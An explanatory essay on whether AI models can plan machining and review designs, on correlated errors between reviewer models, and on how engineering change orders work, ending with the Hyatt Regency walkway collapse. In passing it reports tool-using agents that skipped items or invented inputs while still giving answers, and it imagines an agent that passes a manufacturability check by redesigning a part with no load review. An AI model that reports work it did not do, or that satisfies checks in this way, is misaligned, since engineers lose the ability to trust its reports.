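*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a 2026 test that replaced the expert's overall impression with a mark scheme. Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the hardware company Amodo, gave models engineering drawings of two lathe parts and required a list of operations in a fixed format, with tools and positions. Software then applied 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks to each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts and whether the final diameters were within tolerance.

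A plan generally needs to pass every check, because one mistake spoils the steps after it. If the machinist forgets to reset the lathe's position display after facing the end of the bar, every later length is wrong. A few errors are harmless, such as choosing a four-jaw chuck where a three-jaw would be quicker, but most plans that scored between 95% and 100% still contained at least one error that would ruin the part. If a plan had 40 essential steps and a model had an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, only 45% of its plans would work (0.98⁴⁰). For nine plans in ten to work, the model would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would differ, but a model with a high average score can still produce many plans that ruin the part.

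The models usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the tolerance band. When Andy offered them a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for gripping and parting off, every model rejected it every time. They were worse at planning for later steps. Most models other than Gemini usually failed to turn the outside diameter at least 2 mm past the end of the part, which leaves room for a clean parting cut. The models also sometimes read a 12 mm diameter as 8 mm, or omitted the tailstock after using it correctly elsewhere. On the second, more complex part, no model produced a fully working plan, and many runs returned nothing the software could score.

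The most important result for oversight, which the scores don't capture, is that Gemini flagged possible problems to the designer, as a good machinist would by phone. The prompt let models send such flags, and Andy had put an oddly labelled and unusually shallow centre-drill hole in the drawings. A lathe's tailstock centre sits in this kind of hole, which normally needs to be at least about 2 mm deep. Gemini flagged the hole but still planned the part as drawn. It also pointed out that the drawing had no chamfers (bevelled edges).

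Andy gives this as an example and doesn't report how often models noticed the hole or raised false alarms. The rate of false alarms could determine whether the flags are useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drawings contain a real fault, and a model flags 16 of those along with a tenth of the sound drawings. The designer then receives 114 flags, 98 of them false, and may soon stop reading them.

### A hundred parts in simulation

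Newer models are much better at planning. *MillBill*, published in November 2026, tested systems on 100 parts from a public library. Each system had to write the program that drives a milling machine. A simulator calculated what fraction of the part's surface would be within 0.1 mm of the design. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.3%, writing its own geometry code with a budget of $2 a part, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0%. MillBill, which leaves the geometry to conventional algorithms and lets a smaller language model choose tools and operations, reached 97.4%.

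MillBill's score came mostly from its conventional algorithms. Without its language model, MillBill ran a standard-practice plan and still scored 97.0%. The same small model on its own scored 7.9%, less than the 10.6% an uncut block of metal would have scored. Astra's programs cut too deep over 1.5% of the surface on average, and no further pass can put that metal back, so an average score of 94.3% does not mean that 94% of the parts came out right.

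The simulator also leaves out much of what the models failed at on Karvonen's part. It doesn't check whether anyone can clamp the part, and it ignores bending, vibration and tool wear. Design-to-Plan, an August 2026 system in which several language-model agents plan from a CAD model and a drawing, provides even less evidence about geometry. According to *MillBill*, the system stops before generating cutter paths, so its plans are never run against the part.

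The choice of test parts matters more for oversight. The benchmark excludes any part with more than 0.5% of the unwanted metal out of reach of every cutter, so it leaves out many of the designs that a machinist ought to send back. MillBill does report features it can't reach. But when it finds a hole deeper than the recommended ratio, it passes the warning to its own planning agents so that they can choose a suitable drill. It also treats an inside corner too sharp for any available cutter as inherent to the part rather than an error to fix. This is sensible for a planner, but sending the same warnings to the designer would be a small change to the software and make it much more useful as a reviewer.

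An AI reviewer also has to understand the design it is reviewing. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, gave Astra six CAD models from engineering practice and asked it to identify the features a shop would machine. It was fully correct on three. On complex parts, it treated two separate holes as one and identified the outside of a cylinder as a hole. It took between 24 minutes and two hours per part, so this review would often take longer than designing the part. Astra was better at recognising what a part was for. In a separate test, it classified all 12 parts correctly when it had a list of candidates. Without the list or web access, it identified a quick-disconnect coupling as a one-way valve, because it mistook the function of the valve inside for that of the whole part.

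Reliable tools don't guarantee a reliable report either. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) connected six older models to software that monitors ultrasonic welding and asked them questions such as which of eight welds showed the most tool wear. Three Claude models answered every question correctly, while GPT-4.1 got 39% right. In the failures the researchers traced, the monitoring software had worked properly, but the agent had skipped some welds, named the first on the list or invented an input. A model reviewing a part with 40 holes could likewise measure only 35 and report that all 40 were fine.

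### Asking an AI to check its own work

Plans did not score higher after the model reviewed them, which would have been an inexpensive way to improve them. Andy returned each plan with the full history and asked the model to correct it or submit it unchanged. Some models got only that request, some got a reminder to consider the order, tools and parameters, and some got 20 lines of hints about common mistakes, but scores did not improve in any of these cases.

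In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared design refinement with and without a separate AI critic, called the inspector. Their models built machines from standard parts in a simulator based on the video game Besiege. In one task, the machine had to throw a boulder. The inspector criticised each design for problems such as missing supports before any simulation results were available, and a refiner then changed the design.

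The published averages include only valid machines, those that the simulator could build. If a critique leads the refiner to break a machine, that machine drops out of the average, so the averages understate the damage. The totals below count a broken machine as zero.

| Model | Mean score without critique (valid machines) | Mean score with critique (valid machines) | Total without | Total with |
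|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.67 (5) | 8.18 (5) | 28.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.75 (6) | 1.61 (6) | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 (7) | 0.98 (7) | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5.20 (4) | 5.38 (2) | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.31 (6) | 5.29 (2) | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.47 (3) | 0.31 (3) | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| o3 | 3.08 (3) | 0 (3) | 9.2 | 0 |

The critique helped five models and harmed two when judged by the averages, but helped three and harmed four when judged by the totals. With so few machines, chance could explain several of these differences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong diagnosis can lead the refiner to spoil a machine that partly works.

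Gemini's machines averaged 8.49 before refinement. Refining them without a critique made them much worse, and adding the critique only prevented most of that harm. Once the refiner received results from the simulator, such as where the boulder went and which parts broke, the average rose to 15.73. The same step raised o3's average from 0 to 5.34. The game's physics is simple and these are 2025 models, but the comparison suggests that simulation results help an AI designer more than another model's critique does.

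Newer models still have trouble correcting themselves. In CAD tests by Zou and colleagues, Astra checked and revised its own designs, averaging four rounds when it worked from text. It added missing features and fixed some defects, but the error often rose and fell between rounds, and fixing one problem could cause another. All 12 designs made from text met the listed requirements, but some had gaps or lacked a mechanical connection, problems the requirements didn't cover. The researchers conclude that professionals still need to verify the results.

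### Reviewers that share the designer's errors

A model that draws a 5 mm hole for an M5 bolt is likely to approve the same hole when it reviews the design. Using another company's model for the review may help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when they share a developer or a base architecture. But the paper also found that mistakes are more alike among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend as capability rises. Two excellent models from different companies may therefore miss the same fault.

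*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how much it helps to pair models from different families. Pairs of open models judged the same true and false claims, and the study counted how often both accepted a false one. It read their verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because shared misses depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation, so switching to a less accurate reviewer from another family can leave as many shared misses or more.

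These claims were short statements of fact, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on mechanical drawings. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's output, as an AI design reviewer would.

Machinists have blind spots too, but theirs come from a different education. A machinist who has watched a thin pin bend away from the tool learned about it from experience, not from the text that trained the AI designer. MillBill's geometric simulator also fails in different ways from a language model, since it can miscalculate a shape but a persuasive explanation can't make it ignore one. A check by a machinist or a simulator is probably more useful than one by a second language model, as long as it doesn't depend on the first model's account of what the part is for.

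Machine shops might eventually supply the missing experience as training data. Andy suspects that their hard drives hold a valuable collection of drawings paired with the machine programs that produced the parts. Models trained on it should get better at planning. But these files record what the machinist did, usually without the machinist's comments on the drawing. A model trained only on them might become very good at making parts without learning to recognize when a design is questionable.

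### How many machinists there are

The supply of human reviewers is limited and probably shrinking. The United States has about 298,790 machinists, according to workxyz.pages.dev's *Machinists*, which reposts official figures. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists 55,200 tool and die makers, who make the moulds and dies that factories use, and projects that their number will fall 11% to 49,300 by 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 1% decline for the two occupations together between 2025 and 2035.

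Like that forecast, the previous decade's predicted almost stable employment. The 2020 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* listed 469,500 jobs in 2018 and projected 1% growth by 2028. The recent figures add up to about 354,000 jobs, a quarter fewer. The counting methods may differ slightly, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

The bureau also expects about 30,400 openings a year, roughly one for every 12 people in the trade. With no growth, almost all of these openings come from machinists retiring or changing occupation, so beginners keep replacing experienced people. Karvonen recalls causing thousands of dollars of damage while learning. If shops give the simple parts to AI planners, beginners may also have fewer chances to learn from cheap mistakes.

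By a rough calculation, US machinists could review about 43 million AI-generated designs a year if they all spent 2% of an 1,800-hour year on it, at 15 minutes per design. About 1,200 AI agents would produce that many if each made a hundred CAD models a day. At the median wage of $58,750, each review would cost about $8 in pay alone, compared with the $3 in model fees for Astra to produce a design.

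Companies therefore can't follow NASA's advice to consult the person responsible for the build on every design. The machinist's 15 minutes are most useful on an unfamiliar shape, a part that a factory will make thousands of times, or a part whose failure could hurt somebody.

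## How a finding from the shop floor becomes an engineering change

When a machinist finds a fault in a part, the design stays as it is until an engineer revises it. The company has usually released the design before the fault turns up, so suppliers may have bought material, toolmakers may have made tools, and other engineers may have drawn parts to match. Most large companies therefore use a formal process for engineering changes, as Loch and Terwiesch point out in *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (1999), and don't let anyone simply correct the file.

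### One hole, from report to revision

Suppose a shop is milling 50 aluminium motor brackets. Each has a 5.5 mm hole for a bolt that holds a cover, and the drawing leaves a wall only 0.8 mm thick between the hole and the outside of the bracket. After 12 brackets, the machinist notices that the drill is pushing this wall outwards. Moving the hole 2 mm inwards would make the wall 2.8 mm thick, which should be enough.

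The machinist, or a manufacturing engineer acting for them, writes a change request. It identifies the part and its revision, describes the problem and may propose a solution. Measurements help because someone else has to confirm the fault. Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Managing the Process of Engineering Change Orders*, followed this process at a large car maker developing a climate control system. When a prototype's water pipes leaked, for example, engineers logged the problem, decided who was responsible for it and reproduced it under controlled conditions before choosing a solution.

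The next step is impact analysis, in which an engineer works out what else the solution affects. If the hole in the bracket moves, the hole in the cover and any fixture that guides the drill have to move too. People are often bad at estimating these effects on parts they don't work on. One engineer at the car maker wanted to move a pipe hole by 2 cm in the metal wall between the engine and the passengers, and estimated the cost at about $10,000. The engineer responsible for that wall estimated several hundred thousand dollars, because the change affected how the assembly line held the car.

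Someone with authority over the design and the budget then approves or rejects the request. A project manager at the car maker approved any change that paid for itself within a year, discussed with the finance department those that took two years, and vetoed any that took longer. This payback rule works for cost savings, but it is no use for a safety fault, where the benefit of the change is preventing an accident.

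If the manager approves, the company issues a change order with instructions for making the change. A designer moves the hole in the CAD model and drawing, which become revision B, and purchasing orders the new parts. Brackets made to revision B won't fit the old covers, so many companies would also give the bracket a new part number. A change made without a new part number, like the one to General Motors' ignition switch, is much harder to trace later.

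The order also has to state which units it applies to. For a product already in production, this might be every unit from serial number 501 onwards, with instructions to use up, rework or scrap the old stock. The car maker typically built about 70 prototypes per project, in five to ten waves over one or two years. Most projects had more than 1,000 change orders. An engineer who wanted a new pipe material would ask for it "from wave 6 onwards". When the new parts arrived, engineers tested them, and if the fault was still there, they had to start again with another order.

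### Permission for one batch

The shop can't leave 38 brackets unfinished while all this happens. An engineer can let a limited number of parts depart from the drawing. Many companies call this a deviation permit if the shop asks before making the parts, and a concession or waiver if it asks afterwards. An engineer might measure the 12 finished brackets and accept them under a concession, then issue a deviation permit for the other 38 as long as their walls bulge by less than 0.2 mm.

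Both permissions end with the batch, and the drawing stays at revision A. That is sensible for an accident that is unlikely to recur, such as a bar of slightly the wrong alloy, but not for a design fault, because the next order will have the same thin wall. Permits are still tempting because they are quick and everyone gets their parts. A company could limit this problem by opening a change request whenever a shop asks for the same permission twice.

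### What 41,500 change requests show

*Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* (Giffin et al., 2009) analysed about 41,500 change requests from the eight-year development of a large sensor system. *Multilayer Network Modeling of Change Propagation for Engineering Change Management* (Pasqual, 2010) studied the same requests, which covered 46 areas of the system. Most of the hardware came from an older system while the software was largely new, so the data are better evidence about software than about hardware such as brackets. *Change propagation in large technical systems* (Giffin, 2007) also notes that some of the requests weren't technical.

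Only 48.2% of the requests led to a change. Pasqual gives an acceptance rate of 71%, but this is an average over engineers, so an engineer who made one request counts as much as one who made hundreds. If one engineer gets 40 of 100 requests accepted, and four others make one request each and get it accepted, the average over engineers is 88%, although the company accepted only 42% of the requests. Neither figure measures how often the person reporting a problem was right. A manager may reject a valid request because it duplicates another, or because the correction would cost more than the fault.

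Some changes come from customers whose requirements have shifted, and others from problems that engineers discover in their own work. In the sensor programme, change activity peaked late, when engineers were integrating and testing the parts of the system. Similarly, the motor plate's fault became obvious only when an assembler tried to fit the bolts.

The data are much weaker on causes. Each record names the area affected, the person who submitted the request and the people who handled it. It also has fields for the stage at which the problem originated and the reason for the defect, but Pasqual reports that people often left them blank. As a result, the organisation couldn't reliably identify which kinds of design mistake it kept making, even with eight years of records.

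### Ten days of work and months of waiting

At the car maker, the work on one change took no more than ten days in total, but Terwiesch and Loch found that the process often took months and occasionally more than a year. For most of that time the request was waiting on somebody's desk. They explain the delay with a standard formula for queues:

waiting time ÷ task time = ½ (Vₐ + Vₚ) × u/(1 − u)

Here u is the share of working time a person is busy, Vₐ measures how irregularly requests arrive, and Vₚ measures how much the time needed for each request varies. In an illustrative example, Vₐ and Vₚ are both 1, and 19 requests arrive each week. A simulation engineer spends two hours on each request, so the engineer is busy for 38 of 40 hours, or 95% of the time. The average request waits 19 times as long as the task takes, so it spends 40 hours with the engineer, including the two hours of work.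 The whole process takes 64.2 hours for about 5.5 hours of work.

A small increase in requests would make this far worse. If AI-generated designs raised the number from 19 to 19.8 a week, the simulation engineer would be busy 99% of the time, and the average request would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, to get through simulation. Most companies would probably notice a twentyfold rise in designs and hire more people, but they might not expect a 4% rise in change requests to matter.

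Batching adds more delay. The project manager in the example decides on changes only at a weekly meeting, and toolmakers prefer to collect several changes to a mould before taking it apart. Both habits save effort, but a machinist who hears nothing for three months may reasonably conclude that reporting faults is a waste of time.

Some of the remedies are simple. If the simulation engineer works up to two extra hours in busy weeks and leaves early in quiet ones, the time a finding spends at that desk falls from 40 hours to 21. AI could help more. In *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign*, Song, Michalek and McComb (2026) used language models to help redesign an electric car's battery pack after its requirements changed, for instance when the space for it shrank. Conventional search methods could then find workable designs with 80% fewer simulator runs.

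The benefit of speeding up a step depends on where the queue is. In Terwiesch and Loch's example, the simulation engineer spends 0.6 hours of each task preparing files and 1.4 hours simulating. Cutting only the simulation time by 80% would reduce the time a task spends at that desk from 40 hours to about an hour and a half. Making the cost check instantaneous would save no time, because it runs alongside the much longer wait for the project manager. Large companies have a strong incentive to find the step worth speeding up. Song, Michalek and McComb cite a car maker with over 1,000 change orders a month at €20,000 to €50,000 each, or at least €20 million a month.

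### How one change causes others

Moving the bracket's hole forces a change to the cover, and the new cover may press on a cable that runs over it. Engineers call this change propagation. Clarkson, Simons and Eckert used a study of Westland's helicopters to develop a way to predict it. According to Pasqual, they found that a single change there could cost up to $80,000. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001), an early account, describes the risk in terms of likelihood, which is the chance that a change to one part forces a change to another, and impact, which is the share of the second part's design work that engineers then have to redo.

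The figures below are invented for the bracket. The first number in each cell is the likelihood and the second is the impact.

| Part that changes first | Effect on bracket | Effect on cover | Effect on cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | – | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| Cover | 0.3, 0.3 | – | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Cable | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 | – |

The direct risk from the bracket to the cable is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which an engineer might ignore. But the change can also reach the cable through the cover. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and with an impact of 0.5 the risk is 0.15. If the two routes are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.15) = 0.167, more than eight times the direct risk and close to the cover's risk of about 0.20.

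In the sensor programme, most changes didn't spread. About 63% of the requests had no recorded link to any other. Only five of roughly 36,000 initial changes led to five further generations of changes, and none led to more. But 22% of the steps from one change to the next jumped between areas with no direct connection, while the areas between them stayed the same. A lead engineer explained that people in a hurry sometimes bypassed the system's intended structure, for instance by adding a setting to a shared file. A matrix of only the official connections would not show such a step.

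Changes can also spread through schedules. *Managing large engineering changes*, a study of almost 20,000 changes at a maker of chip-printing machines, describes how changes disrupt the timing of one development project and so cause changes in others.

AI-generated design creates another way for changes to spread. A human designer told to move one hole usually changes only that hole, but software that regenerates the whole bracket may also produce a thinner rib and a different corner radius. Singh and colleagues found that AI models editing a part with a complicated history often damaged the rest of it. Someone then has to work out which differences between revisions A and B the change order authorised.

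### Tracing a change through aircraft wiring

Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, built a benchmark for a version of this problem in aircraft electrical systems. A revision might reassign a connector pin for a cooling system, as an engineer asked, but also include an unrelated change to a wire's thickness. Conventional software first compares the old and new designs and lists every difference. A language model then picks the differences that the engineer's request refers to, or declines to answer. Fixed rules trace the effects through a map of components, wires, pins, requirements and tests. Because the model only picks the differences, an engineer can tell whether a wrong report began with a misread request or a mistake in the tracing.

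The benchmark has 168 invented cases and is scored by F1, which is 1 if a method picks all the right changes and no others. On 96 cases where the request contained a distinctive name or value, a simple text-matching rule scored 1, while the best of three language models scored 0.78. On 12 cases that described a part only by its connections, the rule scored 0 and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.64. People on the shop floor may well describe parts this way, since a machinist is more likely to mention "the hole by the wall" than its number in the CAD model.

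The models did much worse with more changes to choose from. On the 96 easier cases, one model's score fell from perfect with four changes to 0.51 with 64. The models also rarely flagged a request as unclear. Two of the three declined none of the 24 requests they should have declined. A rule that rejected selections without matching text raised the number declined to 16 for every model, but the share of valid requests they answered fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. With the rule, they still produced a report for four of the six self-contradictory requests.

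These were small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, that a company can run on its own computers. Current frontier models would probably do much better. With any model, though, the software may decline a request or return something unusable, and Shoaib and colleagues warn that it must not then show the engineer an empty report that looks like "no impact".

### An agent that redoes the analysis

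When a change reaches a part, an engineer often has to repeat its stress analysis. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an AI agent on this work at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine parts. A neighbouring component had changed, so the engine maker sent new loads. The file had a different format, imperial instead of metric units, and different names for the points where the loads apply. The engine maker had also asked for one set of forces to be multiplied by 1.04. An ordinary script would have stopped at the new file format, but it could have used the wrong units or left out the factor without warning.

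The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, read the company's written procedure, planned the work and wrote code to prepare the loads. Tools the company had already verified did the engineering calculations. The agent handled all four differences correctly in all ten runs. This is encouraging, but ten successes in a row show only that the true success rate is probably above 74%, at 95% confidence. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that showing a 90% rate would take 29 successes in a row, and a 99% rate would take 299.

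Two engineers also used the agent and got the same correct result. One approved its plan and checked the finished work, while the other, who was new to such tools, asked for one step at a time and learned the task along the way. According to the paper, this kind of job could become an exhausting supervisory role in which engineers spend their days checking a machine and lose the satisfaction of solving small problems. The evidence comes from software engineering, not from the two engineers at GKN. The risk is still a serious concern for change management because the same engineers would have to assess the machinists' reports, and a tired engineer might approve a change without asking why the hole was so close to the wall.

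### What to correct when an AI drew the part

If a person drew the bracket, talking to them about the thin wall may also improve their next design, but an AI designer doesn't normally learn from a change order unless somebody arranges it. The engineer therefore has to decide whether to correct only this design or also the process that produced it.

| Correction | What the engineer does | Which later designs improve |
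|---|---|---|
| The part | Moves the hole 2 mm in the CAD model | Copies of this bracket, until someone regenerates it |
| The prompt | Asks for at least 2.5 mm of metal beside the hole | Later versions of this bracket |
| The design rules | Adds the minimum to the company's automated check | Every part that goes through the check |
| The model | Sends the case to the developer for training or testing | Possibly every customer's, after a future release |

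The engineer has to change the part in any case, because the shop needs a correct drawing. But if the engineer changes only the CAD model, the fault can return. Six months later, someone may reuse the original prompt to generate a slightly wider bracket, and the software may put the hole back beside the wall. The prompt is a little like a program's source code, and correcting only the output leaves the original mistake in place.

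Within a company, a machinist's finding spreads furthest as a design rule, like those NASA has drawn from shop experience. A rule can also spread a mistake, so it should name the process it applies to and the reason for it. For example, a minimum of 2.5 mm may be right for drilled aluminium but needlessly heavy for a printed part. Terwiesch and Loch recommend that engineers share similar information before anyone proposes a change. Their example is a note that one hole can't move, another can move within 15 mm, and a third region must have no holes. An AI designer could take such a note as a constraint.

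Correcting the model could help the most people, but the company that owns the bracket usually can't do it. The developer may want thousands of examples before training on this kind of fault, and the next version may fix the wall but introduce another problem. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require a company to repeat its tests whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or the design practice changes. A company that reports a fault to a developer therefore needs its own rule in the meantime.

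### Recording which model produced the design

To choose the right correction, an engineer has to know how the fault arose, but four different causes can produce the same finished CAD model. The prompt may have specified a narrow bracket that left no room for the hole. The design rules may have had no minimum, or the AI model may have failed to apply one. An engineer may also have moved the hole by hand after the software finished.

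Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the engineer can run the original prompt, say, 20 times to see whether the thin wall recurs. If eight of the brackets have it, the fault is not a one-off. The engineer then corrects the prompt and runs it another 20 times. If no thin walls appear, the remaining rate is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. This test requires the exact prompt, the attached files and the same version of the model. If the developer has updated the model in the meantime, the thin walls may disappear for reasons unrelated to the new prompt.

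The records also let the company use one report to check parts that nobody has made yet. It can list every design that came from the same model version and a similar prompt, and measure the walls beside their holes before a shop cuts any metal. It can also compare how often each version produces the flaw, since 12 thin walls among 400 parts from one version are much more worrying than 12 among 4,000 from another. That comparison needs a record of every design, including those that never caused trouble, so the company has to record each design when the software generates it rather than wait for a machinist to complain.

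Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend that companies fix and log the model, the prompt, the tool versions and the inputs for each run. For a generated part, the log should also include the design rules in force and any edits people made afterwards. Engineers on the sensor programme often left the reason for a defect blank, so relying on people to type all this in would be unwise. The design software can record almost all of it automatically, and the agent's conversation log may explain why the part has its shape, which would help whoever answers the machinist's call. The machine shop needs only an identifier on the drawing, which the machinist can copy into the change request. It doesn't need to see the records, some of which may be confidential.

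## The Hyatt Regency walkways: a fabricator's change and its approval

A formal change process sends a workshop's suggestion back to an engineer who can work out what else it affects. At the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, a steel fabricator suggested a change that made two suspended walkways easier to build, and the engineers approved it without calculating how it would change the loads. On 17 July 1981, a year after the hotel opened, both walkways fell into the lobby during a tea dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

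Daniel Duncan was the project engineer at G.C.E. International. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, was the engineer of record, the licensed engineer who seals the structural drawings and is responsible for them. Havens Steel Company made and erected the steel. Federal scientists later determined why the steel failed, and Missouri's licensing authorities heard 27 days of evidence about who had approved what, so readers can trace the change from one reviewer to the next.

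### One rod or two

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) describes how the engineers meant to support them. Each walkway would rest on three steel box beams. A rod from the roof would pass through each end of every beam, and a nut and washer underneath would hold the beam up.

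In Duncan's drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the roof, through the fourth-floor beam, to the second-floor beam about 9 metres below. The upper nut sat partway up the rod and could only be wound on from the bottom, so the rod needed a thread all the way up to that point. According to Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017), Havens asked to replace each rod with two to avoid threading the whole rod. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from that beam, 102 mm further in, and held up the second-floor walkway. Each new rod needed a thread only near its ends.

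Let P be the load that one walkway puts on one of its connections, where the nut presses on the beam. With a continuous rod, the fourth-floor and second-floor nuts each carry P, and the rod above both nuts carries 2P. With two rods, the fourth-floor beam bears P from its own walkway and another P from the lower rod. The upper nut alone holds up that end of the beam, so it carries 2P.

It is as if two people were hanging from one rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the other's ankles. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands have to hold twice as much.

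### What the connections could carry

Marshall and colleagues tested copies of the connections and a beam from the wreckage. The building code required a safety factor of at least 1.67, meaning that a connection should hold at least 1.67 times its design load before failing. The table gives the figures for one fourth-floor connection in kilonewtons (1 kN is about the weight of 100 kg).

| | One continuous rod | Two rods |
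|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Strength expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Strength estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Estimated strength as a share of expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The original design already violated the building code, because its connections could only just hold their design load. Each beam consisted of two steel channels welded together along their edges, and the nut pressed on the thin metal beside the weld, with no plate to spread the load. The fabricator's change doubled the load on this joint.

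The walkways stood for a year because they were rarely full. On the night of the collapse they held at most 63 people in total. The most heavily loaded connection carried about 95 kN. The walkways' own weight accounted for 84 kN of that, which alone was roughly all the connection could hold. When one connection gave way, the other five could not carry its load. With the continuous rods of the original design, no connection would have carried more than about 51 kN that night, and Marshall and colleagues conclude that the walkways would have survived.

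(Some accounts say that the finished connections had 31% of the required strength. That figure is really the load at the time of the collapse, 95 kN, divided by the 302 kN that the connection should have been able to hold.)

### Ten days for 42 drawings

A fabricator turns the engineer's structural drawings into shop drawings, which show each piece of steel as the workshop will make it. The engineer then reviews them, and at the Hyatt no work could start until the engineer had approved them. Havens's drawings showed the two-rod version.

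Havens testified that it had telephoned G.C.E. for approval of the change, but Texas A&M University reports that G.C.E. denied receiving the call. According to Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), the engineer approved the change by telephone on the understanding that a written request would follow, but none did. The appeal judgment in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988) treats it as established that Havens asked and Duncan approved. A written request might not have led anyone to do the calculation, but it would have given somebody a document to assess.

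Havens then became too busy to finish the shop drawings and passed them to an outside detailer, a specialist in drawing steelwork. The detailer did no calculations, assuming that somebody had already designed the two-rod connection. G.C.E. received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979, with a request to hurry, and returned them with its approval stamp on 26 February.

A G.C.E. technician checked the sizes and materials of the steel and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. The upper rods had an allowable load of 95 kN and a design load of 181 kN, so they violated the code in both the one-rod and two-rod designs. When asked about the change, Duncan answered that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". He was right about the loads in the rods but wrong about the load on the fourth-floor connection.

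One of the architects also asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was. Duncan and Gillum later argued that the architect had been asking about its appearance, but the court did not believe them. Duncan testified to having done one of the necessary calculations, but G.C.E.'s files had no record of it. The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of unusual connections like this one, but nobody did it. Gillum approved the drawings too, relying on Duncan and the design team.

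By his account, Gillum was responsible for about ten engineers, each supervising six or seven projects, or about 65 projects in total. If he had divided a 40-hour week evenly among them, each project would have had about 37 minutes.

### Whose job the calculation was

Gillum's defence was that structural engineers customarily leave connections between steel parts to the fabricator, and that the connection on the structural drawings was only a concept. Havens believed that the structural engineers had already designed it. Havens employed engineers who could have designed the connection, so either company could have found the fault if it had known that the design was its responsibility.

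The Missouri commission that heard the evidence agreed with Havens about the drawings, which looked finished, included no request for the fabricator to design anything, and left out load figures that Duncan had written on earlier sketches. Banset and Parsons (1989), in *Communications Failure in Hyatt Regency Disaster*, consider this kind of confusion between engineer and fabricator a more fundamental cause of the collapse than the weak connection.

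Gillum also objected that he could not accept responsibility for the shop drawings because he had no authority over the people who prepared them. This is a reasonable complaint in general, but he did have the power that mattered here, since Havens could not start work without his firm's approval. Smith rejected the argument from custom as well. Missouri law made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed part of it in writing, and it exempted a fabricator's employees from licensing. If the engineer could hand the design of a connection to them, no licensed person would be responsible for it.

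Duncan and Gillum lost their Missouri licences, and G.C.E. lost its certificate to practise. The court upheld these penalties but struck out one finding against Gillum because nobody had formally charged him with it. ASCE's conduct committee recommended expelling Gillum, but its board found him "vicariously responsible", not grossly negligent, and suspended him for three years.

### A suggestion that made the steel easier to make

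Havens's objection to the original rod was good manufacturability feedback. Cutting 9 metres of thread is slow, and handling the rod on a building site can damage the thread. The fabricator was well placed to see this problem and find a way round it, but less able to see how its solution changed the load, because the drawings didn't give the loads and the detailer thought the calculation was finished.

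Many workshop suggestions resemble the Hyatt fabricator's change. A machinist who asks for a larger corner radius, a thinner rib or a bolt in a different place is proposing a new design, which may be too weak even if the shop can make it. Both the person who understands the fabrication problem and the person who understands the load have to agree to the change. Automated design tools could quickly skip the load review. An AI agent that receives "cannot thread this rod" from a manufacturability check may replace the rod with two and pass the check without anyone reviewing whether the new design can carry the load.

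The analysis also has to cover parts that the change doesn't alter. The Hyatt change kept the original nut and washer under the fourth-floor beam, so someone comparing the old and new details would have seen the same upper connection with one extra hole nearby. An engineer could now use software to repeat the stress analysis after every change with little effort, but the analysis would catch the overloaded connection only if the model included the beam's thin metal around the nut. Many models simplify a bolted joint to a fixed point, and such a model would not show the beam's end failing under any load.

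### Later chances to find the fault

In October 1979, part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E. reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel. The owner also hired another engineering firm, but only to investigate the roof.

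G.C.E. testified that it had asked three times for its own representative on site during construction, and that the owner did not agree because of the cost. Such a person probably would not have found this fault. Marshall and colleagues found that the builders had followed the shop drawings faithfully, with sound materials and generally good welding, so an inspector comparing the steel with the drawings would have passed it.

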